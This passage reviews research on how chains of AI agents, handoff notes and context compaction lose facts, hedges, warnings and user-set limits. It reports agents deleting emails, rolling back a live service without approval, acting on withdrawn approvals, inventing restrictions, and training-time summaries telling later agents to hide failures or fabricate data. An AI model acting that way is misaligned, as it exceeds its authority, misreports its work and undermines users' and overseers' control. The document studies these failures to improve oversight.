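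Forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the changes relay agents make, but a reminder in the prompt has some effect on them too. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original degree of certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 51% to 40%, and upward and downward changes became about equally common. That removes the bias, but with 40% of paraphrases still altered, no single message is very trustworthy.

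### When several views share one report

An orchestrator often receives a concern as one of several views that it has to combine. Ghafouri and Ferrara came closest to studying this situation with a text that set out three views on how much personal data organisations should be able to use. One stressed the benefits, one the risks, and one the effect on public trust. After 100 hops, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The share of texts with an explicit acknowledgement that every option has a drawback fell from 100% to 59%.

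The printed final version is a numbered list of three "trade-offs", such as "Trust vs. Effectiveness", and no longer attributes a view to anyone. Over the chains, words that present an issue as a framework became 74% more common, and the use of instructional words such as "ensure" and "prioritize" nearly tripled, although the texts rarely took a side.

In a report about the migration, this could be worse than an omission. Suppose the subagent that checked the backup recommends waiting, and the one that checked the schema recommends going ahead. If a relay summarizes this as "Migration planning involves balancing speed against recoverability", the summary is true and uncontroversial, but the reader would not learn that there is a disagreement to settle or that one subagent has looked at the log.

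The figure of 0.91 probably overstates the loss, because a view counted as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared. The printed list still mentions misuse, privacy, transparency and pattern recognition, so all three subjects survive in some form, but no longer as positions that people hold for reasons.

In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested whether weaker arguments lose more of their content when they appear beside stronger ones. They wrote four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family houses, and four about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each set had a strong and a weak argument on each side. "Strong" here means that a consideration comes readily to mind and seems relevant to people, so a weak argument can still be valid. The environmental case for denser housing, for example, counts as weak because it takes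 several steps of reasoning. Each chain carried either all four arguments or only one, and the researchers scored each argument by the share of its eight key phrases that survived.

When the arguments were sent together, strong ones kept 25% of their phrases and weak ones 14%. When they were sent alone, the difference was small for housing, and for the speaker the weak ones kept slightly more. Being sent with other arguments lowered the share of phrases kept by an average of 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones, but with only eight arguments this contrast was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Arguments for and against the proposals survived equally well, so there is no sign that the relays were biased against objections.

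The apparent advantage of strong arguments may partly reflect the choice of key phrases. The printed final text about the speaker is mostly a list of headings: "Free Expression, Educational Value, Physical Safety, and Institutional Reputation". The key phrases for the free speech argument include both "free expression" and "expression", and those for safety include both "physical safety" and "safety", so each of these headings matches two of eight phrases, or 25%. The headings for the two weak arguments match only "educational" and "reputation", which is one of eight phrases each, or 12.5%. A chain that kept only the four headings would therefore produce a gap of 12.5 points in favour of the strong arguments, close to the 13.3 points measured for this topic.

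Arguments kept more of their phrases when they were sent alone than when they were sent with others. The argument about the university's reputation kept 38% of its phrases alone and 15% with others, and the environmental argument kept 34% and 14%. An agent relaying four points seems to keep the name of each and drop the reasoning, as the second orchestrator did when it wrote that schema, permissions and backup had been reviewed. A developer might therefore do better to send a warning in its own message, though even when sent alone these arguments lost more than 60% of their phrases.

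### Worry, anger and the final rewrite

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how well emotional intensity survives retelling, using five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, from a flat announcement to one beginning "I'M SHAKING". A model rated their intensity from 1 to 7. Over 100 hops, the most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65, and the next fell from 5.05 to 1.50, ending below a post that had started at 3.16. When all five were passed along in one text, the range between the calmest and most intense passages shrank from 4.54 points to 1.29. Most of the fall in overall intensity came in the first ten hops. A relay chain is therefore a poor way to convey alarm, and a reader cannot infer from a calm message that the sender was calm.

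The kind of emotion lasted longer than its intensity. In a further set of posts about the same move, each written to express one emotion, a model picked the dominant emotion after various numbers of hops. The last column shows the result after the extra rewrite for a human reader:

| Original emotion | Same emotion after 10 hops | After 100 hops | After the rewrite for a person |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
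| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

The model had to choose one of these five emotions and could not answer "none", so it would have labelled a text anxious even if only a trace of worry remained. Even so, anxiety survived a hundred agents almost every time, then mostly disappeared in a single step when the instruction changed from telling the next agent to telling a human (last column). In that step, more than half of the anxious posts and 37% of the angry ones became hopeful.

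This may be the most worrying result in the set for someone who relies on agents, because every chain that reports to a person, however short, has such a step. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that training a model to be helpful to people leads it to cheer them up. But the example invites encouragement, since a person who is frightened about a new job in a strange city might well want it. A model has less reason to find a hopeful side to a truncated backup log. The facts in the library article came through the same step unchanged. Repeating the test with technical warnings would be useful.

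### What readers could tell

To see whether people notice the damage, Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 participants for each kind of text. They gave some the original and others a version that had been through 100 hops followed by the final rewrite.

On four factual questions, readers of the original library article averaged 81% correct, and readers of the relayed version averaged 42%. Most readers of the relayed version knew the cost of the project (78%) and the level of public support (88%), but almost none knew how many jobs it would create (2%) or who had doubted the timeline (1%). The answer choices for the last question were the mayor, the library director and Tran. Of these, the relayed text mentions only the mayor. Because the source of the doubts was missing, many readers probably attributed them to her, although she plans to sign the measure.

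Readers of the relayed text were less likely to feel that they had enough information (an average of 2.86 on a seven-point scale, against 3.49 for the original). Those who read about the controversial speaker found the relayed text much less fair to both sides (4.46 against 6.46) and felt less sure of their own opinion, though the opinion itself did not change. Readers also found the relayed personal posts less genuine, and the intense one made them less inclined to reach out to its writer.

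People evidently cannot be relied on to notice from the final text alone that a message has become more or less certain through retelling. Readers judged the relayed sweetener texts more credible than the originals and their level of confidence more appropriate. For the hedged text, the rating for appropriate confidence rose from 3.72 to 4.74, even though the relayed version mentioned research and eating habits that were not in the original. Relaying may not make normal writing more credible, because these originals were unusually bad. One had so many hedges that it was hard to read, and the other was a rant.

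### How far the results carry

These results are less solid than the 100 runs per text make them look. Repeating a chain shows how much the outcome varies when the same model starts from the same words, but not what would happen with other texts. Very few texts were tested: one news article, one topic for certainty, one text with several viewpoints, two policy debates and a handful of posts about moving to Seattle. Another news story might give a quite different ranking of what survives. Ghafouri and Ferrara also used a single model. They expect others to behave similarly, but did not test this. The study by Belem and colleagues supports them on certainty, since all five models it tested often altered certainty, but the models differed in how much they altered it and even in which direction.

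Much of the loss happens early, so the number of hops matters less than it seems. By the fifth hop, the hedges, claims, quotations and percentages in the library article, which have half-lives of one to three hops, are gone from more than half of the chains. Names and dates, with half-lives of seven hops or more, would usually still be there. So a person at the end of a short chain would probably learn who was involved and when, but have a poor idea of how sure anyone was. It is unknown how far the tentative and confident sweetener texts had converged by the fifth hop.

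The most serious limitation is the instruction given to the relays. It did not tell them to keep names, hedges or objections, so any relay could drop a doubt as unimportant. Ghafouri and Ferrara leave modified instructions to future work, so their results cannot show how much would still be lost if the relays were told to leave nothing out.

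## Relays told to pass on every fact

Zeng ran the test that Ghafouri and Ferrara left for future work. Every relay had to pass on the whole message, so a missing fact is clearly an error.

One of Zeng's twelve-fact briefs, about a software release, names the ticket's owner, a reviewer and the person on call. It gives a deadline, a budget, a version number and the share of users who will get the change first. It also specifies which migration must come first, when the team may deploy, and that nobody may roll back the database schema.

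### Six hops with a strong model

Each chain ran for six hops and used one of five formats. Free prose left the wording to the relay, and precise prose added an instruction to be exact. The three structured formats were JSON with a fixed set of named fields, triples such as (ticket, owner, Felix Okafor), and key-value lines such as "owner: Felix Okafor".

The strong relay was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a commercial model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The same model also did the grading, in separate calls at a temperature of zero, and had to answer "unknown" if the message lacked the answer.

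After six hops, the strong relay had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and the worst format had lost about one fact for every three briefs. Most of that loss came at the first hop, when the agent converted the original brief into the chain's format. Later agents copied what they received almost perfectly. The true first-hop loss may be smaller, because the measured loss could include the grader's reading errors as well as the relay's omissions. Zeng cannot separate the two because the grader never answered questions from the original brief.

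An orchestrator usually has other work to do while it passes a message on. Zeng simulated this by giving the strong relay extra analysis to do at every hop. The relay generated 24% to 53% more text, measured by cost, but the share of facts it kept changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. However, a relay that starts near 100% has spare capacity, and Zeng did not repeat the test with the weak model.

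A second strong model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gave slightly less clear-cut results, and the budget ran out partway through its test. Measured by word matching, it kept more than 99% of the facts in JSON and precise prose, 95.1% in free prose and 90.7% in key-value lines. Only free prose kept losing facts after the first hop. Some of these losses may be harmless rewording.

### What a small model loses

The weak relay was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Zeng ran it in compressed form on one consumer graphics card. After six hops, it had kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. The differences between formats were 8.7 times as large as with the strong relay on the same briefs (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 15.5).

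The formats lost facts at different points in the chain. These are the word-matching scores:

| Format | After hop 1 | After hop 6 | Points lost in between |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Precise prose | 94.7% | 81.5% | 13.2 |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 16.6 |
| JSON | 84.2% | 80.0% | 4.2 |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 18.5 |
| Key-value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 13.2 |

Free prose scores three points higher than JSON at the start of the chain but nine points lower by the end. Turning a paragraph into JSON is hard for a small model, which has to find each fact, choose the right field and get the punctuation right. Once a fact is in its field, the next agent mostly just has to copy it. Prose is easier to write, but agents tend to rephrase it at every step, and a weak model drops or garbles something each time it does.

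Zeng attributes JSON's good record to its fixed fields. An agent that receives an empty "deadline" field can see that something belongs there, whereas nothing shows that a key-value line is missing. Structure alone does not explain the result, because triples and key-value lines are also structured and both drifted badly.

Precise prose did best overall. By the grader's scores, it still led JSON by 6.3 points after six hops, although the interval (−1.0 to 13.0) includes zero. If each format kept losing facts at its current rate, JSON would overtake precise prose at about hop nine or ten. Zeng flags this as a guess beyond the data, and few working chains are that long. With the strong relay, precise prose messages were also 26% shorter than JSON ones, and their generated text cost about 63% less because the model did four times as much hidden reasoning before writing JSON.

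Zeng advises choosing the format to suit the weakest relay in the chain. This is sensible, since a company might use a small model as a relay to save money. Zeng also suggests having a strong model write the JSON once and small models copy it, but did not test this. The experiment also doesn't show how strong a relay has to be, because the two models differ in maker and compression as well as size, and Zeng tested no models between them.

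### A wrong name at hop three

Keeping every fact is only good if the facts are right. Zeng therefore planted an error and watched what the weak relay did with it:

1. Three agents relayed the brief as usual.
2. Zeng made two copies of the message from hop 3. In one copy, a program replaced the ticket owner's name with a name that appeared nowhere in the brief, so that "Felix Okafor" became "Hassan Petrov". The other copy stayed as it was.
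3. Three more agents relayed each copy separately.
4. A program checked whether the false name was still in the final message, and the grader answered the usual twelve questions from both versions.

The false name survived in 83% of chains with key-value lines, 97% with JSON and 100% with precise prose. In the untouched copies, the true name survived in 86% to 100%. The relays therefore passed on the false name about as often as the true one, and the format that was worst at keeping facts was also the most likely to lose the false name. The test could use only chains in which the owner's name had survived until hop 3, which left 28 to 37 chains per format. Restricting the test to the 17 briefs that qualified in all five formats barely changed the range.

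No agent could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the message contradicted the false name. A message that raises a concern often includes evidence that a reader can check it against. If a relay changed "the backup is probably incomplete" to "the backup is complete" but kept the sentence about the log stopping before the last table, an attentive agent might notice the contradiction. Zeng did not test errors that a relay could catch in this way. But if the first orchestrator has already reduced the report to "backup reviewed", even faithful relays can only pass on those words.

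Zeng also checked whether the planted error damaged the other eleven facts, and found no sign that it did. The evidence is much firmer for JSON, where the upper end of the 95% interval for extra loss was zero, than for free prose, where it was 13 points. The planted error was in an owner's name, which is an easy case because no other fact depends on it. A wrong deadline could lead an agent to "correct" the deployment dates as well.

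Errors may spread more easily when agents discuss a problem than when they pass a message down a line. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, warn that small inaccuracies can grow into a false consensus as collaborating agents exchange messages repeatedly. In a discussion, an agent can receive the same mistake from several others and take it for independent confirmation, whereas an agent in Zeng's chain receives it only once.

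### From 90.7% to 22.5% in five stages

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) published a very different relay test a few months before Zeng's, in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. They used 200 four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly. Accuracy was 41.2% with two agents in a row, 43.5% with three, and 22.5% with five, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The reasoning model o4-mini fell from 89.9% alone to 37.0% with three agents.

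The prompts explain much of this. Only the first agent saw the question. It was instructed to write two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. In the three-agent version, the second agent had to reason through the choices from that analysis alone, and the third had to pick a letter. The first prompt did not require the agent to copy out the question or the four options. An agent that followed it well might write a thoughtful passage on contract law and leave the next agent to choose between A, B, C and D without knowing what they were.

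The first handoff alone lowered the score by almost 50 points, and a third agent made no further difference, so the number of agents was not the main problem. The further drop at five agents suggests that longer chains do lose more, but most of the useful information was gone by then.

Ao and colleagues also had the first agent send four numbers instead of prose, giving its probability for each of the four options. On 50 of the questions, three agents got 75.2% right with the numbers and 58.1% with prose. They present this as evidence for a more structured interface, but the new format also let the first agent reveal its answer, which it was not allowed to do in prose. An agent that sends "0.05 0.85 0.05 0.05" has told the next one its answer. A fairer comparison would let the prose agent write "probably B". Even so, the four numbers are a compact way to convey how certain an agent is, which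 Zeng's briefs never had to do.

### What no chain can recover

Ao and colleagues ran the experiment to illustrate a mathematical bound. They prove that if all the evidence is available at the start and no agent looks anything up along the way, no arrangement of agents can do better, on average, than an ideal decision maker who sees all the evidence directly. For a chain, they also calculate the loss at each hop.

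Let Y be the truth, M₀ the original evidence and M₁, M₂, …, M_L the messages. Score an ideal reader by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to what turned out to be true. A confident and correct reader has a loss near zero. The extra loss from reading the last message instead of the evidence is:

loss(M_L) − loss(M₀) = I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_{L−1} | M_L)

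Each term on the right is a *conditional mutual information*. It measures how much more a reader who has the later message would learn about the truth by also reading the earlier one.

In the backup example, suppose the log shows the subagent either a 90% or a 10% chance that the backup is incomplete, and the two cases are equally common. An ideal reader of the subagent's report has an average loss of 0.47 bits. If the first orchestrator writes "backup reviewed" in both cases, its reader has even odds and a loss of 1 bit, so the hop adds 0.53 bits of loss. If the second orchestrator copies "backup reviewed" word for word, its hop adds no loss, and the total added by the chain is still 0.53 bits.

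No term can be negative, so a later agent working from the message alone cannot recover information that an earlier one lost. If each message keeps everything relevant to the decision, every term is zero and a chain of any length loses nothing. The bound limits how well a chain can perform but does not predict how much it will lose, so it is consistent with both Zeng's near-perfect relay and the collapse on the exam questions.

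It also shows that the second orchestrator gets new information by opening the log, but not by rereading the status line for problems. The comparison assumes an ideal reader, however. With real models, a second agent may do better than the first from the same text by reasoning more carefully.

### A weak relay or a duty to transform

Zeng explains the gap between the two experiments by proposing that a chain collapses only if its relays are weak or if their job is to transform the content. The comparison with Ao and colleagues cannot settle this, because the tasks, models and measures all differ. A better test keeps the model and the chain fixed and changes only the instruction.

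Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, did this with mathematics problems. They split each solution into stages. Only the first stage saw the problem, and each later stage saw only the previous stage's message. They then ran the same pipeline again, this time showing every stage the problem, and called the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax. They tested 21 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. The largest tax was 40.5 percentage points, for Google's Gemma 3 12B on one set of problems. It solved 15.0% of them when only the first stage saw the problem, 55.5% when every stage did, and 79.5% in a single call.

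The pipeline recovered nothing when Bu and colleagues replaced the problem with blanks in the same layout, so the extra words did not produce the improvement.

In a three-stage version, they rewrote one stage's instruction in two respects. The stage passed on either just the quantities and the question, or also "every relationship stated between them", and it wrote either prose or a list. For Gemma 3 12B, the tax in percentage points was:

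| What the stage had to keep | Prose | List |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

All four cells use the same model, problems and number of stages, so changing the instruction alone can turn a small loss into a collapse. On this problem set, adding the clause about relationships to the list instruction reduced the tax for all nine models tested. This is good evidence for the part of Zeng's explanation that concerns the task.

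It also qualifies the case for structured messages. Zeng's facts are separate items that each fit in their own field. A mathematics problem depends on how its quantities relate, and a list can easily include "12 apples, 3 boxes" but omit that the apples are shared equally among the boxes. A concern is more like the mathematics problem than like Zeng's separate facts. A list could keep "backup: incomplete", "certainty: probable" and "migration: pending" but lose the message that the migration must wait for the backup.

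Better models also lost accuracy. Of the three newest that Bu and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 12B lost 37.0 points, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B lost 22.5 and IBM's Granite 4.1 8B lost 10.0. Gemma 4 12B could do the task, since it solved 86.5% of the problems in a single call.

If only one later stage can see the original, it matters which one. In a pipeline where a single stage condensed the problem, showing the original to the stage after the condensing one recovered 23.5 of a possible 25.0 points of accuracy for Gemma 3 12B, while showing it to the stage before lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. In the migration, the second orchestrator would therefore get the subagent's own report, since it otherwise sees only the first orchestrator's summary.

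These models are all much smaller than the best commercial ones. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test of 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from programming to music notation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were among the strongest models available that spring, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. The errors were few but severe, and the models did not flag them. The test shows that strong models can damage content they edit, though editing one document repeatedly is not the same as relaying a message.

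### Chains of models from late 2026

Liu has run chains on still newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight agents took turns in one of the artificial worlds with hidden rules. Each made one attempt, knowing only the previous agent's 300-character note, then wrote a new note for the next agent. For comparison, a single agent made all eight attempts and kept its whole history.

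All six models did worse in the chain than alone. Over the last four attempts, on a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.12 in the chain and 4.57 alone, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3.77 in the chain and 4.41 alone. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents did about as well as the single agent had after four attempts.

Some of that gap isn't caused by relaying, since an agent can't pass on a rule it hasn't worked out. The figure most comparable to Zeng's is the share of facts stated correctly in one note that were still correct in the next, which was 89% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 87% for GPT-6 Astra. Both did far worse than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did when it only had to copy, but they had to fit new discoveries into the same 300 characters and hadn't been told to keep everything. Some of the apparent loss may also be grading error, because two models that graded the notes disagreed on about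 9% of judgements.

Telling each writer to revise the inherited note instead of starting afresh did not help much. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, its chains scored 1.98 with this instruction and 1.65 with the ordinary request. They scored 3.47 when each writer could consult the record of every earlier attempt, although the note was no longer than before. A relay told to preserve a message can pass on only what the message contains, and here the useful evidence was often in details that earlier writers had no reason to mention.

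False statements persisted less than in Zeng's test. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated a wrong statement in the next note 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra repeated it 49% of the time and corrected it 20% of the time. A likely reason is that each of these agents could test the claim in the world, whereas Zeng's relays had only the message.

Zeng's explanation fits these results fairly well. Strong models lose a great deal when they have to condense, edit or add to what they receive, and a weak model loses facts even when it only has to copy. No experiment here shows a strong model losing a great deal when its only task is to pass on a complete message. But the evidence that strong models can copy reliably comes from one fully tested model, six hops and one kind of brief. Such copying is also unusual in practice, because an orchestrator that only copied its subagents'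 reports would be of little use.

### What the briefs left out

The briefs contained some of the elements needed to convey a concern, including deadlines, an order of work and a prohibition, and a strong relay kept nearly all of them. A request such as "do not start before a person approves" might well survive being relayed too, if someone states it as flatly as the rule about the schema.

The briefs contained no doubts, and no two sources disagreed. They also contained no bad news, such as "the backup may be unusable" for a team that wants to start, so a relay had no reason to soften details such as the on-call contact or the port number.

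There is reason to expect relays to preserve doubts less well than facts. The models that Belem and colleagues tested often changed the degree of certainty even when told to keep it, but they were asked to paraphrase, and a relay can instead copy the original wording. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied a single handoff in 36 invented workplace scenarios. They scored working facts, such as times and decisions, separately from phrases that limit how someone may use a fact, including hedges and restrictions such as "for the coordinator only". A phrase scored 1 if it survived as written, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if gone.

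In ordinary prose summaries, the limiting phrases scored about 0.80 on average. A summary that paraphrased every phrase accurately would score 0.75, so 0.80 need not mean that any were lost. With a cap of 25 words, the average fell to about 0.57, which means that some phrases had weakened or vanished, while the working facts stayed close to the maximum score. Wang and colleagues average hedges together with three other kinds of phrase, so hedges alone may have scored higher or lower.

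Zeng's method could answer the question with a small change to the briefs. A program could write "the budget is probably $40,000, but finance has not confirmed it" in place of a bare figure, and the grader could ask both what the budget is and whether anyone has confirmed it.

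## What summaries and handoff notes do to warnings, limits and doubts

An agent on a long job also passes messages to itself. When files, commands and subagents' reports fill its context window, it writes a summary and works from that, and the software around it discards most of the rest. This process is called compaction. A handoff note serves the same purpose between two agents, or between one run and the next. In both cases the reader has little more than the text itself, so each summary counts as a hop. An orchestrator can receive the subagent's warning about the backup word for word and still lose it an hour later when it summarizes its own context.

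### How an agent hands work to itself

Compaction usually goes like this:

1. The software watches how full the context window is. Most tools act at 90% to 95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.
2. It adds a request for a summary to the end of the history. At this point the model can still see everything, including the user's instructions and the subagents' reports.
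3. The model writes the summary, and the software removes the history. Some tools keep the most recent messages word for word.
4. A fresh context opens with the agent's standing instructions, the summary and a line telling the agent to continue.

The request for a summary can be very short. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) asked agents for what the user wanted, what they had done, what they had found and what remained to do. An unresolved doubt might fit under the findings, but Chu did not explicitly ask for doubts or for who has to approve what. In the next context, the agent was shown the summary as its own earlier writing. Often no person reads such a summary. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that a summary is a new text in a different voice, which can change what seems settled and how cautious the next agent is.

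When the window fills again, the model summarises the old summary and the newer work together. Salle and colleagues forced this compaction at 160,000 tokens (word fragments), and two OpenAI models went through it an average of 15 to 28 times per run. A single agent can therefore create a longer chain than Claude Code's five levels of subagents.

### Limits that disappear

Most research on compaction is about instructions from users, not warnings from agents. The instructions most like warnings are limits on how an agent may do its job, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". These limits resemble the last part of the backup warning, the request to let a person decide. Both are easy to lose because the agent can finish the job without them.

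*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user told it only to carry on, and it deleted emails in 30 of those sessions.

The summary kept the limit in just 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the limit (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 that kept it (8%). In the 47 sessions that lost the limit but had no deletions, a user who looked only at the inbox would have assumed that the limit still held. When the user repeated the limit straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. This may be because the summary could also misstate the task. One summary had changed the task from suggesting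 deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, so the repeated limit conflicted with a false account of what the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues then planted 15 different limits in histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. But in 44 real coding sessions studied by Salle and colleagues, summaries kept 81% of 269 user instructions.

Part of the gap comes from what each group counted. More than a third of the instructions in the coding sessions described what to build, and summaries lost 6.2% of those, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. The average of 17% also includes two methods that shorten a history without using a language model to summarise it, and these kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the limits, depending on the kind of conversation.

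The planted limits may also have looked out of place, because many of the histories were separate conversations joined together. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 limits that people had written in real software projects, using the histories of agents that worked on those projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Those tests mostly used open-weight models, while the coding sessions came from Claude Code, so better models may explain much of the rest of the difference.

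Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the limits only to continue correctly. An agent that forgets what it is building can also reread its own files, but an instruction to leave something alone may exist only in the conversation. The backup warning is partly recoverable. The log is still on disk, so the agent could rediscover the fault if it had a reason to look, but the request to let a person decide is not in any file.

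Summaries can drop limits even when the request for a summary asks for them to be kept. In another test, Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The request for a summary explicitly mentioned constraints that should persist. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

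Across models, the first summary in a run was missing an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The increase probably overstates how fast a single model loses rules, because only runs with many compactions contribute to the later figures, and models that compacted often may also have dropped more rules. Still, nothing in the process restores a rule once a summary has left it out.

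### Who writes the summary, and how short it is

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later included a request that would break it. While the rule was still in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. When they had never been given the rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so the rate after compaction was almost two-thirds of the rate with no rule.

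As Chen tightened the word limit on summaries from 300 to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The second orchestrator's status line about the migration is even shorter, at ten words.

Chen also had some models continue from summaries that other models had written. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summary, but in 53% when it worked from one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures are rough, with only 15 runs per pairing, but the pattern held for the other agents too. A model can't follow a rule that was left out of the summary, so putting a company's most cautious model at the end of a chain helps little if a careless one writes the summaries.

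Chen also found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, but by only 6 points for general safety norms such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training and will often follow them unprompted. But a model can't learn in training that the log of one particular backup stops before the last table, so a warning like that depends on the summary, as an organisation's own rules do.

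The effect also depended on where the rule came from. In a test with three models, violations did not rise when the rule was in the agent's standing instructions, which compaction leaves alone. They rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. A subagent's report normally reaches an orchestrator as tool output, so a warning in it has no more protection from compaction than the file listings around it.

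### What agents do without the limit

An agent that has lost a limit may still behave well, because it is cautious by default or never has the chance to do harm. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separated these possibilities in 1,800 simulated runs with five models. The agents did ordinary jobs, such as sorting mail, moving a dataset or recovering a cloud service, and always had an allowed way to finish.

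In the first 1,200 runs, the experimenters varied three things: whether the job was urgent, whether the agent's summary still contained the limits, and whether the agent had a tool that could overstep them. These were the shares of runs in which the agent did something unauthorised that took effect:

| Limits in the summary | No tool to overstep them | Tool available |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Present | 0% | 9% |
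| Removed | 0% | 55% |

Urgency mattered much less. In the worst of these four conditions, it raised the share from 49% to 61%.

Ying and colleagues then tried ten new kinds of job, all urgent, with the limits removed and the tool available. Agents overstepped in 62% of runs, and in none when the limits were restored. On the four jobs with the worst results, they also tested a compacted history. Agents overstepped in 87% of runs when the compacted history left out the limits and in none when it kept them, so shortening the history did no harm as long as the limits stayed in.

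One of the four jobs closely resembles the migration example. An agent was preparing to roll a live service back to an earlier version and had been told to wait for the release owner's approval. The compacted history kept the goal and the target version, but not the need for approval. In all 25 runs, the agent changed the live service itself.

The experimenters removed the limits themselves, so these figures show what happens after limits are lost but don't measure how often summaries omit them. The inbox experiment is more useful for that question because the agent produced the summary itself.

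One remedy that works well in tests is to store limits separately and copy them into every new context. Chen's version added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each message from the user and keep a running list of limits, which retained over 90% of them. But that model reads only the user's messages, so a warning that a subagent raises halfway through the job would never get onto the list.

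### Permissions that nobody gave

Summaries can also add false restrictions and permissions. Chu gave agents invented office and coding jobs, each with a ledger of permissions against which anyone could check a summary's statements about approval. On new jobs, 1.2% of the summaries by the small model Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by gpt-oss-20b contained a restriction that did not exist. False permissions appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates are probably higher, because two copies of a Claude model checked only the summaries that a program had flagged as suspicious.

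To test whether the false permissions affected what agents did, Chu reran the next agent in each job from the moment of compaction, four times with the original summary and four times with harmless filler in place of the false sentence. Agents took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs with the false permissions and in 7 with the filler. Agents that had the full history took none. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 of 48 runs to 11.

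The evidence on false restrictions was weaker. In the test Chu specified in advance, agents asked for unnecessary or misdirected confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the filler, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). A second test, which Chu planned after seeing the first result, showed an effect (p = 0.027), but it came mostly from one of the two models. A third showed no significant effect (p = 0.11).

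Deleting a false restriction may do little because the agent still does not know what it is allowed to do. Many of these restrictions appeared after an agent asked to publish something in the wrong place and was refused. In the summary, the refusal became a requirement to get approval before publishing. When Chu replaced the false restriction with what the agent was actually allowed to do, including where it could publish, agents asked for confirmation in only 43 of the 148 runs.

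Most of the false permissions followed something a person had said. Of the 42 that Chu traced, 18 followed an approval that someone had given and then withdrawn, and 21 followed a remark by a person with no authority to approve anything. In one job, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary included the approval, with a condition attached, but left out the withdrawal. In two of four runs, the next agent renamed the folder.

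Withdrawing an approval is much like raising a concern, since someone has had second thoughts and wants the work to stop. If a summary drops the withdrawal but keeps the earlier approval, the work still seems approved, which is worse than the reader hearing nothing about approval at all. The same could happen in the migration if the person in charge approved it on Monday, the subagent found the fault on Tuesday, and the summary kept only the approval.

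These small models may behave differently from those that companies deploy, but Chu also cites reports from OpenAI about its own models. During training, some compaction summaries included instructions for the next agent to hide failures or make up missing data without saying so. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and reports that better grading later lowered the rate.

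Some invented restrictions are easy to prevent. Chu's standing instructions originally included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu rewrote it to require approval only for actions named in the rules or the user's request. On new jobs, the share of summaries with a false restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

### A slot that takes one answer

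Doubts are harder to preserve than limits, because an agent may never write them down. Shi and colleagues argue that a handoff often accepts only one answer, so a hesitant "yes" in a field called "backup complete" looks the same as a confident one. They call this confidence laundering, because the next agent trusts the answer more than it should.

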